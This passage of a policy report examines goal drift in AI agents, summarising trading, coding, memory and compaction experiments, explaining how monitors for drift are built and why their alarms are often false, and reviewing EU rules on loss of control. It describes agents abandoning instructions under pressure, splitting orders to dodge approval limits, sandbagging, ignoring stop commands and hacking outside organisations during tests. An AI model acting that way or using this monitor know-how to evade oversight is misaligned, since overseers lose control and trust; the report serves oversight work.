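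It is unclear from the two documents how much attention agents will get relative to other risks. Version 2.0 covered nearly thirty risks, and version 3.0 ranges from hallucination and biased data to foreign export controls on chips, which TC260 classes as an inherent risk of AI. CAICT observed that Chinese safety tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions. In May 2026, AI Safety in China announced that the main finding of Concordia AI's risk monitoring platform was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

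## Experiments on goal drift and what monitoring for it requires

A spending limit stops an expensive order, but it doesn't show the manager whether her agent still pursues the goal she set. Checking that requires comparing the agent's behaviour with its instructions over a long run. Arike and colleagues made this comparison with their trading agents in 2025, and a version of the study later appeared in conference proceedings as *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. Experiments from 2026 confirm some of their findings, but others no longer hold for newer models.

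### The trading experiment

Arike and colleagues chose stock trading because software can count purchases and sales, whereas a model's account of its own goals may be wrong. They divided the stocks into those that served the goal in the system prompt and those that served a competing goal. An agent told to minimise emissions could buy shares in a clean company or in a more profitable polluter, and money spent on one could not be spent on the other.

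In the baseline runs, the agent faced no pressure to abandon its goal. In the pressure runs, which lasted 30 simulated quarters, it also read news about more successful rivals, complaints from stakeholders and employees, and distracting technical questions. After it bought the wrong shares, it received articles praising the new strategy.

In a harder setting, called goal switching, the agent started with a temporary goal. Under one system prompt, for example, it had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. This phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, and the researchers scored the ten quarters that followed. In a fourth setting, they added pressure during those ten quarters.

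The score for drift through actions is:

GD(actions) = max(0, φ(baseline) − φ(test))

Here φ is the money the agent put into stocks that serve its assigned goal, divided by all the money it could have invested, over the whole scored period. If the agent invests 80 per cent of its budget correctly in the baseline and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The score is measured against the baseline because an undisturbed agent may also leave some cash idle, which isn't drift. An agent that does better under pressure than in its baseline scores zero.

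Goal switching also needs a score for drift through inaction:

GD(inaction) = max(0, ψ(test) − ψ(baseline))

Here ψ is the share of the final portfolio still in stocks that served the temporary goal. If an agent should have sold its polluting shares but still has 30 per cent of its portfolio in them, compared with 5 per cent in the baseline, it scores 0.25, even if it placed no wrong orders after the switch. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

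The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each run. When the prompt only stated the goal, all four drifted under pressure. Action scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most when the goal was profit, scoring above 0.9. Adding a few sentences that told the agent this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other one reduced drift significantly in every case.

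These sentences were not enough for goal switching. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of zero in all 240 runs and showed only slight drift through inaction in the hardest conditions. Inaction scores were consistently higher than action scores across models.

The wording of the pressure also mattered. An email explaining how the agent could help pension funds by seeking profit worked better than a blunt demand to change course. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that real agents rarely face two mutually exclusive goals or such persistent pressure. They also advise against using the test to compare future models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already close to the best possible score.

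### What held up with newer models

Menon and colleagues repeated the trading test in 2026 with models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Under pressure alone, the newer models showed practically no drift over 30 quarters. All runs used a more explicit prompt than the original study did, which reduces drift, but GPT-4o mini still drifted under the same prompt, so the models must have improved as well.

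Menon and colleagues changed the score so that an agent could recover from an early mistake:

GD(t) = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) ÷ T

S is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal at time t, M is the money in the other stocks, and T is the total budget. With 80 per cent of the budget in the right stocks and 20 per cent in the wrong ones, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. If the agent sells the wrong stocks and puts the money into the right ones, the score returns to zero.

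The weakness to inherited drift appeared when a new model took over for ten quarters from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal after taking over. Models that reason at length before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini did so consistently. In the hardest handover, after a temporary phase of 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift. Most of the others recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the old stocks. Arike and colleagues had found the same drift through inaction in earlier models.

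The results were milder in a simulated emergency room, where the system prompt told agents to put insured patients first, while deaths and messages from the administration pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most models returned to the instruction after taking over from an agent that had drifted. All these scores are limited because they measure departure from an instruction rather than harm, and in this test many people would prefer the agent that drifted towards treating the sickest first.

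Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested goal drift in software development in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. Each agent received 12 programming requests and a standing rule, such as to skip a repeated security check to save time. The code contained comments with arguments against the rule. When the rule favoured speed over security, GPT-5 mini broke it increasingly often, and in every run by the ninth request. It drifted far less when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. In one test, Grok Code Fast 1 drifted in the opposite direction, abandoning a privacy rule when comments stressed the usefulness of personal data.

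These pressure experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) covers GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3, which built browser games in runs of several hours and around a thousand model calls. A language model reviewed samples from each quarter of a run and judged that the work still served the task in 96 to 100 per cent of cases. On the largest tasks, Kimi K3's figure was lowest in the first quarter of the run, at 84.5 per cent, and highest in the last, at 96.2 per cent, which is the opposite of gradual drift. However, these agents had one goal and nobody pressed them to abandon it, so the result doesn't show how they would handle pressure or a predecessor that had drifted.

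Drift may also have a limit. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that it levelled off in long conversations and that reminders of the goal lowered that level. GPT-5 mini's rise to complete violation suggests that the limit can be very high when the pressure continues. Keeping the goal in view also doesn't ensure that an agent finishes the task. *Push Your Agent* (2026) gave the coding agents Claude Code and Codex numerical targets of 50 and 100. They did better than weaker agents but still had trouble persisting to high counts, and a checklist in the prompt didn't raise their success rate.

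### How well the experiments isolate the causes

Context length explains little of the goal drift that Arike and colleagues measured, though it is the most obvious explanation because the original instruction gets further away as the record grows. To test length alone, they replaced the temporary phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token. Drift fell sharply in every case except Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaction score.

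Length can still cause problems indirectly, because when a record grows too long, the software around an agent often replaces older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents a rule, such as a ban on emails to outsiders, let them work until compaction took place, and then asked for something the rule forbade. Across seven models, violations rose from 0 to 30 per cent. Agents broke the rule 38 per cent of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when the summary kept it.

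Chen then tested one model, GLM-5.1, to separate the effect of deleting the rule from the effect of a long record. The model never broke the rule when it was visible in a long, uncompressed record. It broke the rule in 60 per cent of runs when given a summary that omitted it, and in none when the rule was restored to the same summary. This is the clearest causal result in the literature on drift, although it concerns a rule that disappears all at once rather than a goal that shifts slowly.

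A rule in the system message, which survived compaction, lost none of its effect. Copying the rule back in after each summary also restored full compliance and took about 47 tokens. After compaction, models broke rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit, in 50 per cent of runs, whereas general safety norms, which training had already instilled, lost much less of their effect.

Arike and colleagues favour imitation as the cause of goal drift. To test it, they replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless sentences and kept the rest of the record. Drift scores rose with the number of meaningless examples, and the models most affected also tended to drift more in the original test. Most of those correlations were not statistically significant, so they call the evidence suggestive.

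Menon and colleagues' handover experiments are better evidence because they tested the same model with and without a history of goal drift. But that history came from another model, and in the main pressure test it was a single GPT-4o mini run. To test the effect of a model's own history, the researchers had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters and then changed the system prompt to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept buying for profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Imitation of their earlier actions would explain why the first two persisted, but so would a failure to detect the changed prompt.

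A model's obedience to the system prompt in a direct conflict is a poor predictor of drift. Menon and colleagues followed the system prompt immediately with a user message that contradicted it. The two GPT-5 models always obeyed the system prompt. Qwen3-235B obeyed it next most often, yet was among the models that drifted most after a handover. Gemini models often followed the user message instead, but they coped well with a changed system prompt.

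Saebo and colleagues came closer to identifying the causes of the drift by reversing each pair of values and running every version with and without the comments. Removing the comments isolates the effect of pressure, and the difference between the two directions points to values the models acquired in training. The researchers still describe their causal analysis as limited and do not claim to have determined the causes with confidence.

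Memory carried between sessions may also cause goal drift. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) makes a conceptual argument that drift comes from biases that build up in an agent's memory. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested a related effect in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. They gave models either neutral memories about a user or memories that revealed a trait, such as impatience, and then assigned an unrelated professional task. In one scenario, a memory that the user skims novels led the agent to choose a quick check over a thorough one before merging a large product catalogue.

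With the neutral memories, between 5 and 12 per cent of the critical settings changed for the worse, depending on the model. With the biased ones, 38 to 83 per cent did. This comparison separates the effect of the memories' content from the effect of having memories at all. When Dabas and colleagues swapped in memories from other scenarios, so that the wording no longer matched the task, GPT-5.4 still showed 41 per cent of the effect and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed 85 per cent. The results show that stored preferences can affect unrelated work, but they do not measure how often this happens in an ordinary office, because the researchers deliberately refined the 105 scenarios to produce as much drift as possible.

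### Building a monitor

Monitoring the supplies agent starts with a record of the authorised goal. The manager saves a dated copy of her instruction where neither the agent nor the summarising software can alter it, and adds every change she approves. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) covers cases where each step looks reasonable but the steps together exceed what the user authorised. The paper's four types of drift can serve as headings for the record.

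| Type | What the manager authorises | A departure the monitor should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Stock counts and suppliers' price lists | The agent reads staff home addresses to compare delivery options |
| Tools | Ordering accounts at three shops | The agent uses an email account to negotiate with a fourth shop |
| Scope | Purchases for this office | The agent changes another department's delivery settings |
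| Time | One order at a time, within the month | The agent sets up a subscription that continues into next year |

The record should cover the agent's job as well as the latest request. If a colleague asks the supplies agent to book her holiday flights, the booking does what she asked but falls outside the agent's job. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) handles such cases with a lasting profile of the agent's purpose, based on the agent's role and the intentions of the organisation and the developer.

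Next, the manager turns the goal into expected behaviour that software can check. She might specify that at least 90 per cent of spending goes on paper, toner and coffee, and that an order follows within two days when stock runs low. The second rule is needed to detect drift through inaction. An agent that stops reordering toner makes no suspicious purchase, so a monitor that only screens purchases will miss the change.

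Software outside the model should log every tool call with its details, its result, any approval, and the version of the goal in force at the time. It should also log each compaction of the agent's context, since rules can be lost there. The software also has to track where data came from throughout the session, because the significance of a call can depend on the calls before it. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up customer records, which the user may read, and then emails the results to an outside partner. Somebody who examines the email call alone may not realise that it contains customer data.

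A monitor can compare a proposed action with the agent's goal using fixed rules, a measure of similarity or a second language model. Fixed rules work for clear conditions, such as whether the supplier is on the approved list. For vaguer goals, *AgentTether* (2026) converts the current goal and the proposed action into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculates how far apart they are. Buying printer paper would be closer to "keep the office supplied" than renting a van would be.

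*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift consists of steps that are each plausible, and that a check at the end may come after much wasted effort. Monitoring software should therefore check for drift while the agent works. It also needs to look at the whole run, because forty small furniture orders can each pass a check that their total would fail.

The alarm level sets how large a departure triggers a warning. *AgentTether* makes the monitor most sensitive to destructive actions and least sensitive to searches for information. A language model confirms high-risk cases before the monitor intervenes. The manager could likewise let the agent browse furniture catalogues but hold any order that includes a chair.

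The manager's response should depend on whether the agent's departure from its goal continues. The network equipment company Cisco, in *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, distinguishes a brief deviation that the agent corrects itself from one that continues towards harm. A correction by the user doesn't count as self-correction, because the agent might otherwise have continued. For a small departure, the monitor can restate the goal. For a larger one, it can hold the order and alert the manager, who may need to stop the agent or roll back its work. She should then look for the cause, because Cisco separates drift from goal hijacking, and a departure that started with a supplier's web page needs different defences. By Cisco's definition, some of the "drift" that researchers provoked with emails and code comments might count as hijacking.

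### Actions and stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this text as well as the log. In the original trading study, the two sources agreed. When Arike and colleagues asked agents at the end of a run what goal they were following, the models with higher drift scores named the wrong goal more often. GPT-4o mini named the wrong goal in a large majority of runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

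Later results show how a monitor that relies on stated goals can fail. In the handover tests, several of the newer models named the right goal but still left money in the wrong stocks. Someone reading their reasoning would have missed the drift but could have seen it immediately by checking the portfolio.

Saebo and colleagues compared two methods of detecting violations on the same coding runs. They searched the agents' code for fixed patterns, such as whether a setting for anonymising data was on or off, and also used Gemini 3 Flash to look for signs of an intentional violation. The pattern search proved more reliable. In some runs without pressure, it found violations that the language model did not classify as deliberate. Saebo and colleagues suggest these may have been simple failures to follow the rule.

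The disagreement between the log and the agent's stated reasoning is useful because the log shows that the agent broke a rule and the reasoning may help explain why. In 2026, developers reported that stated reasoning had become less dependable for this kind of monitoring. A sensible monitor therefore raises alarms based on actions and uses the reasoning to investigate them. It should not cancel an alarm about a purchase that clearly exceeds the agent's authority just because the agent gives a reassuring explanation.

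### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if drift is rare. Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 agent sessions drift, and its monitor detects 95 per cent of drifting sessions but wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy ones. On average, it would flag about 100 healthy sessions and 9.5 drifting ones.

- True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9, or about 100
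- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 99.9) = about 9 per cent

About 10 of every 11 alarms are therefore false, and reviewers will come to expect the next one to be false too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Perplexity and Anthropic both regard a similar problem, approval fatigue, as a core weakness of human oversight, because people who see many confirmation requests start to approve them without scrutiny.

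Even if the monitor caught all 10 drifting sessions, only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be real. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise that share to nearly half. A second check that keeps 95 per cent of the true alarms and dismisses 90 per cent of the false ones would have much the same effect, leaving about 9 true alarms and 10 false ones. This assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, which is doubtful if both are language models reading the same text.

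The 1 per cent false-alarm rate is much worse if it applies to each action instead of each session. Assuming the errors are independent, a healthy session of 100 actions would then have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and a session of 1,000 actions, about the length of the game-building runs, would almost certainly have one. Buyers can't interpret a vendor's claim of "99 per cent accuracy" unless they know whether it was measured per action or per session.

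The calculation also shows that monitoring is most worthwhile where drift is common. Suppose that drift affects 1,000 of 10,000 sessions in which an agent takes over a drifting predecessor's record. The same monitor would produce 950 true alarms and 90 false ones, so 91 per cent of its alarms would be real. Nobody has established such rates for agents in ordinary use, but the experiments suggest closer monitoring after handovers and compactions. A company could accept more alarms in those sessions and set a higher alarm threshold for routine ones.

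### When replanning looks like drift

A good agent changes its plans when circumstances require it. If the approved shop runs out of paper, the supplies agent should try another approved shop, but any monitor that uses the original plan as its reference would wrongly count this as drift. The problem is worse in long runs, because more of the agent's later work responds to events that nobody foresaw.

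*3D GameDev Arena* measures separately how well an agent keeps to its goal and to its plan. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its initial plan completely in the first half of a run but only 91.4 per cent of the time in the last quarter, while its score for serving the goal stayed at 100 per cent. Nearly all the work outside the plan still served the goal, and it typically concerned additions approved after the agent wrote the plan. A monitor that checked the work against the initial plan would have raised false alarms, while one that checked it against the current authorised goal would have let the work continue.

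The reply to the objection therefore holds when approvals are specific and recorded. If the manager verbally approves a lamp but never updates the record, the monitor will flag a legitimate purchase. If the goal is as vague as "Keep the office comfortable", the monitor could allow an order for forty chairs, because comparing the order with the goal will not reveal that the manager had something else in mind.

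*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a harder case. An agent that changes its priorities because of new intelligence is adapting properly, but one that optimises for a mistaken reading of its commander's intent has drifted, even though both may cite the same order. The review concludes that testers lack a general criterion for goal drift and that distinguishing it from acceptable adaptation remains an open problem.

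A recorded authorisation can also drift along with the agent. The manager might approve a desk lamp, then a better lamp, then a chair to go with it, until the record permits purchases she would have refused at the start. She can guard against this by periodically comparing the current authorisation with the first one. The monitor can show her the differences, but only she can decide whether she still agrees with the changes as a whole.

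### What official guidance asks for

Chinese and Singaporean guidance on monitoring refers to abnormal behaviour, which is broader than goal drift. China's Implementation Opinions support tools that detect abnormal agent behaviour, and TC260's version 3.0 calls for technical monitoring to prevent loss of control over agents. Version 3.0's clause on planning risks comes closest to covering goal drift but prescribes no way to monitor for it.

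According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Singapore's framework for agentic AI lists four triggers for human approval: "outlier behaviour", high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and limits that users set. None of these provisions mentions goal drift as something to monitor. The *Singapore Consensus*, which is a scientific document and not government policy, includes real-time monitoring of agents among its research priorities.

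The wording affects what a company would build. An anomaly detector usually learns what is normal from past behaviour. If furniture's share of the supplies agent's spending rises by two percentage points each month, no single month looks unusual, but the share grows by 24 points in a year. The same detector would probably flag a sudden order for fifty face masks during an epidemic, even if the manager had requested it. A company could satisfy a requirement to detect anomalies without recording what its agents are supposed to do.

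## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. The Code starts with the model inside the agent, whereas China's framework lists the risks of agents and the controls that should contain them. The Code names loss of control as a risk that developers of the most advanced models must manage, but each developer chooses its own methods and justifies them to a regulator. The Code is supranational, since the Commission acts for 27 member states, and signing it is voluntary.

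The Code elaborates on binding duties in the AI Act, an EU regulation from 2024. Article 55 of the Act requires providers (the companies that develop models and put them on the market) to test any general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk", reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out these duties in more detail, in ten commitments and four appendices. The European Commission describes the Code as one way for providers to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign it has the same duties and must show by other means that it meets them.

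### Which models the chapter covers

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would reach that number in about twelve days. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be affected. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years and urge the Commission to raise it or to consider capabilities as well.

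Releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have extra time, until 2 August 2027, to bring them into compliance.

The chapter applies to models, not AI systems. In the Act's terms, an agent is a system because it combines a model with tools, memory and other software. However, signatories recognise that they should consider the software that others can be expected to build with their model, and they must test the model with the kind of tools it will have in use. A provider that expects customers to build purchasing agents therefore can't test the model only as a chatbot.

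### What a provider must examine

Loss of control is one of four "specified" risks, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Providers must always assess these four, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its summary. For other risks, such as harm to the environment, the provider first determines whether its model poses them.

The Code defines loss of control broadly and lists possible origins, including deception, self-replication and attempts to gain power. An appendix names 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other circumstances that may be sources of risk. A capability is something the model can do, a propensity is something it tends to do, and an affordance is something its surroundings let it do. The entries most relevant to agents and goal drift can apply to the office manager's supplies agent.

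| Kind of source | Wording in the Code | What it could mean for the supplies agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" | The model can plan a year of orders |
| Capability | "capabilities to evade human oversight" | It can split a large order to stay below the approval limit |
| Capability | "capabilities to use tools" | It can fill in a shop's order form |
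| Propensity | "misalignment with human intent" | It tends to buy whatever is discounted, though the manager asked for paper |
| Propensity | "harmful resistance to goal modification" | It keeps ordering toner after the manager has cancelled toner |
| Affordance | "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)" | It has logins at three shops and can call on a second agent |
| Affordance | "level of human oversight (e.g. degree of model autonomy)" | The manager reads the order log only on Fridays |

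None of the entries mentions goal drift. "Misalignment with human intent" comes closest, but a propensity is a standing tendency of the model, whereas drift develops during a run and may come from the accumulated record. "Resistance to goal modification" is almost the opposite problem, because a drifting agent changes its goal too easily. Still, a tester might struggle to tell drift from resistance. Two of the models that Menon and colleagues tested kept buying in line with their old goal after the system prompt changed, and a provider could classify that result as either.

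A provider could therefore complete the whole list without running any test that lasts as long as the trading experiments. It would risk breaching the Code, which requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, could ask why a company that sells a model for month-long tasks has tested it for only an hour.

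The Commission's scientific advisers raised a similar concern in October 2026. They told the Commission that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. No data accompanies the claim. It also seems to conflict with the trading experiments, in which newer models mostly withstood pressure, unless the advisers meant a wider range of misbehaviour than goal drift.

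### Risk tiers and the decision to release

Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For loss of control, the signatory must define risk tiers, which are a kind of capability threshold. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For risks other than the four the Code specifies, a signatory may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

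Suppose a provider's second tier begins where a model switches off its own monitoring in 10 per cent of test runs. The Code requires a safety margin, because testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability, the model may improve later, and safeguards may fail. If the provider sets the margin at 4 percentage points, a model that succeeds in 7 per cent of runs counts as having reached the tier. The provider must then have in place the safeguards that its Framework prescribes for that tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

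The provider may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. These obligations are stricter than anything in China's framework, which leaves the decision on release to the company. But the provider chooses the 10 per cent and 4-point figures and defines "acceptable", so a company that wanted to avoid these obligations could set its tiers high.

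The AI Office is the main protection against this. It receives the full Framework within five business days of the company approving it, and normally a Model Report on each new model by release. In the report, the company must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that conclusion would no longer hold. The report also includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The public gets only summaries, and only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

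The AI Office can challenge a company's tiers only if it has staff who understand the tests. The experts who led the drafting of the Code called for 100 staff in the Office's safety unit. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission added 38 people to the Office as a whole in July 2026.

Tiers are also poorly suited to capturing goal drift, because they must refer to capabilities but need not refer to propensities. Two models that can both work alone for a week could fall into the same tier, even if only one gradually abandons its instructions.

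The Code contains little about execution limits. Its examples of safety measures do not include spending caps or approval checkpoints. Most of them change the model or restrict who may use it, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or admitting only vetted customers. One example is specifically about agents and suggests incident monitoring tools, special communication protocols and ways to identify models.

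The Code mentions sandboxes in an appendix on insider threats, which counts models as possible insiders alongside dishonest employees. The sandboxes are meant to stop a model from copying its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, out of secure storage. A provider may use another measure that achieves the same aim. Securing the weights protects the developer's property and prevents a model from running where nobody can stop it, but an agent can still harm outsiders while its weights remain in secure storage.

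### Outside evaluators

Companies that design their own tiers and run their own tests have a conflict of interest. The Code therefore also requires testing by independent evaluators who have no financial or managerial dependence on the provider. These evaluators should get enough time, and under the Code 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations. They also receive the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which shows what the model might do if the safeguards failed.

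Both teams have to guard against sandbagging, the underperformance in tests that TC260 also warns about. The Code suggests methods such as giving the model more computing time, better tools and extra training before measuring what it can do.

A provider need not bring in outside evaluators if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment, or if the provider searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter a good deal because few organisations can test for loss of control.

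After release, the provider must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning where available. It cannot sue them for publishing their findings if they follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. The provider must also monitor the model in any agents it runs itself. It can do this through user complaints and bug bounties, among other methods, and the Code does not require it to watch every run for drift.

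### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

A signatory that learns that its model was involved in a serious incident must send a first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm.

| Deadline | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| 2 days | A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the removal of model weights by a thief or by the model itself |
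| 10 days | A person's death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights |

The reporting period begins when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. If a provider discovers on 1 June that its model has attacked another company's servers, the first report is due by 6 June. The provider then updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. If it resolves the incident on 1 September, the final report, with a root cause analysis, is due by 31 October.

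Under the Code, loss of control alone does not trigger a report. If an agent ignores a stop command for an hour until a technician unplugs the server, and nothing is damaged, none of the four reporting deadlines applies, although a regulator would want this kind of early warning. The episode might count as a near miss, which can oblige the provider to review its Framework and update its Model Report. The AI Office would then learn of it through an updated document, probably weeks or months later. California's Senate Bill 53 similarly treats loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

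### Human oversight of high-risk uses

Article 14 of the AI Act deals with human control more directly, but it applies to uses of AI rather than to models. It covers AI systems in sensitive fields such as recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it automatically, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control.

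The supplies agent would fall outside Article 14. If the office used the same model to rank job applicants, the article would apply, and the recruiter would be entitled to a system she could stop. The model's capabilities don't affect whether Article 14 applies, though they determine nearly all of what the Code requires.

Article 14 does not yet apply because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the high-risk rules in the summer of 2026, as Sage IT's *How does the EU AI Act apply to AI agents* explains. The rules will now apply to the listed sensitive uses from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Until then, the Act's main binding provisions on loss of control are those for providers of the largest models.

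### Agents that a third party builds

An agent can fall outside both the Code and Article 14. Suppose a start-up builds the supplies agent on a large provider's model and adds payment tools, a long-term memory and broad permissions. The large provider has tested its model with tools, but not with these logins. The start-up has no systemic-risk model, so the Safety and Security chapter doesn't apply to it. Article 14 doesn't apply either, because buying toner is not a high-risk use.

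The model provider's compliance does not fill this gap. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* explains that this compliance does not cover another company's agent, and that a company that launches an agent under its own name may be that system's provider. The start-up may then have to tell people they are dealing with an AI. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists other EU legislation that can apply, including laws on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability. But no rule in the AI Act requires the start-up to cap what such an agent can spend or to make it wait for approval.

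Some critics have asked whether the EU AI Act covers agents at all. The Act defines an AI system by the outputs it generates, such as predictions, content or decisions. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warns in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) that this definition may not capture what agents do on their own. The legal question of whether an agent's purchase counts as an "output" has practical consequences, since much of the Act depends on the definition.

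The Commission replies that no change is needed. Its help desk for the Act, quoted in *Agents and the EU Act* by the security company Netskope, states that the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents" and that agents are not a separate category. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, took the same position in Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026), arguing that the Act is neutral between technologies. Netskope agrees that agents are AI systems but objects that the Commission has still not said whether an agent's actions are outputs.

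The Commission's answer is reasonable, but it settles only whether the Act applies, not who has to manage loss of control in the finished agent. Supervision is also divided. If one company makes both the model and the agent, the AI Office supervises both, while national authorities supervise most agents that other companies build. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a channel through which these companies can report a model provider's violations. This helps a start-up that gets poor information about the model, but not an office manager whose agent came from a start-up that was careless with permissions.

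### Signatories, powers and fines

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, when its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers loss of control, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

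The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now examine models itself and restrict their access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The higher maximum of 7 per cent or €35 million applies to prohibited uses of AI.

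The AI Office first used its powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first letters to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets:

- One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.
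- The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

A provider that sends incorrect or misleading answers can be fined, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Mätzler's analysis of 2 December 2026 still describes the letters as the first stage of enforcement.

### Whether the Act reaches a model that escapes from a test

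In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations during tests that summer. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, adds that the Office's questions to leading providers include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Such containment is an execution limit, which the Code says little about.

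The companies may have a good legal defence. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, tells businesses in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the Act doesn't cover research, testing or development before a product reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the legislators never imagined agents escaping during tests. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Office won't police the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

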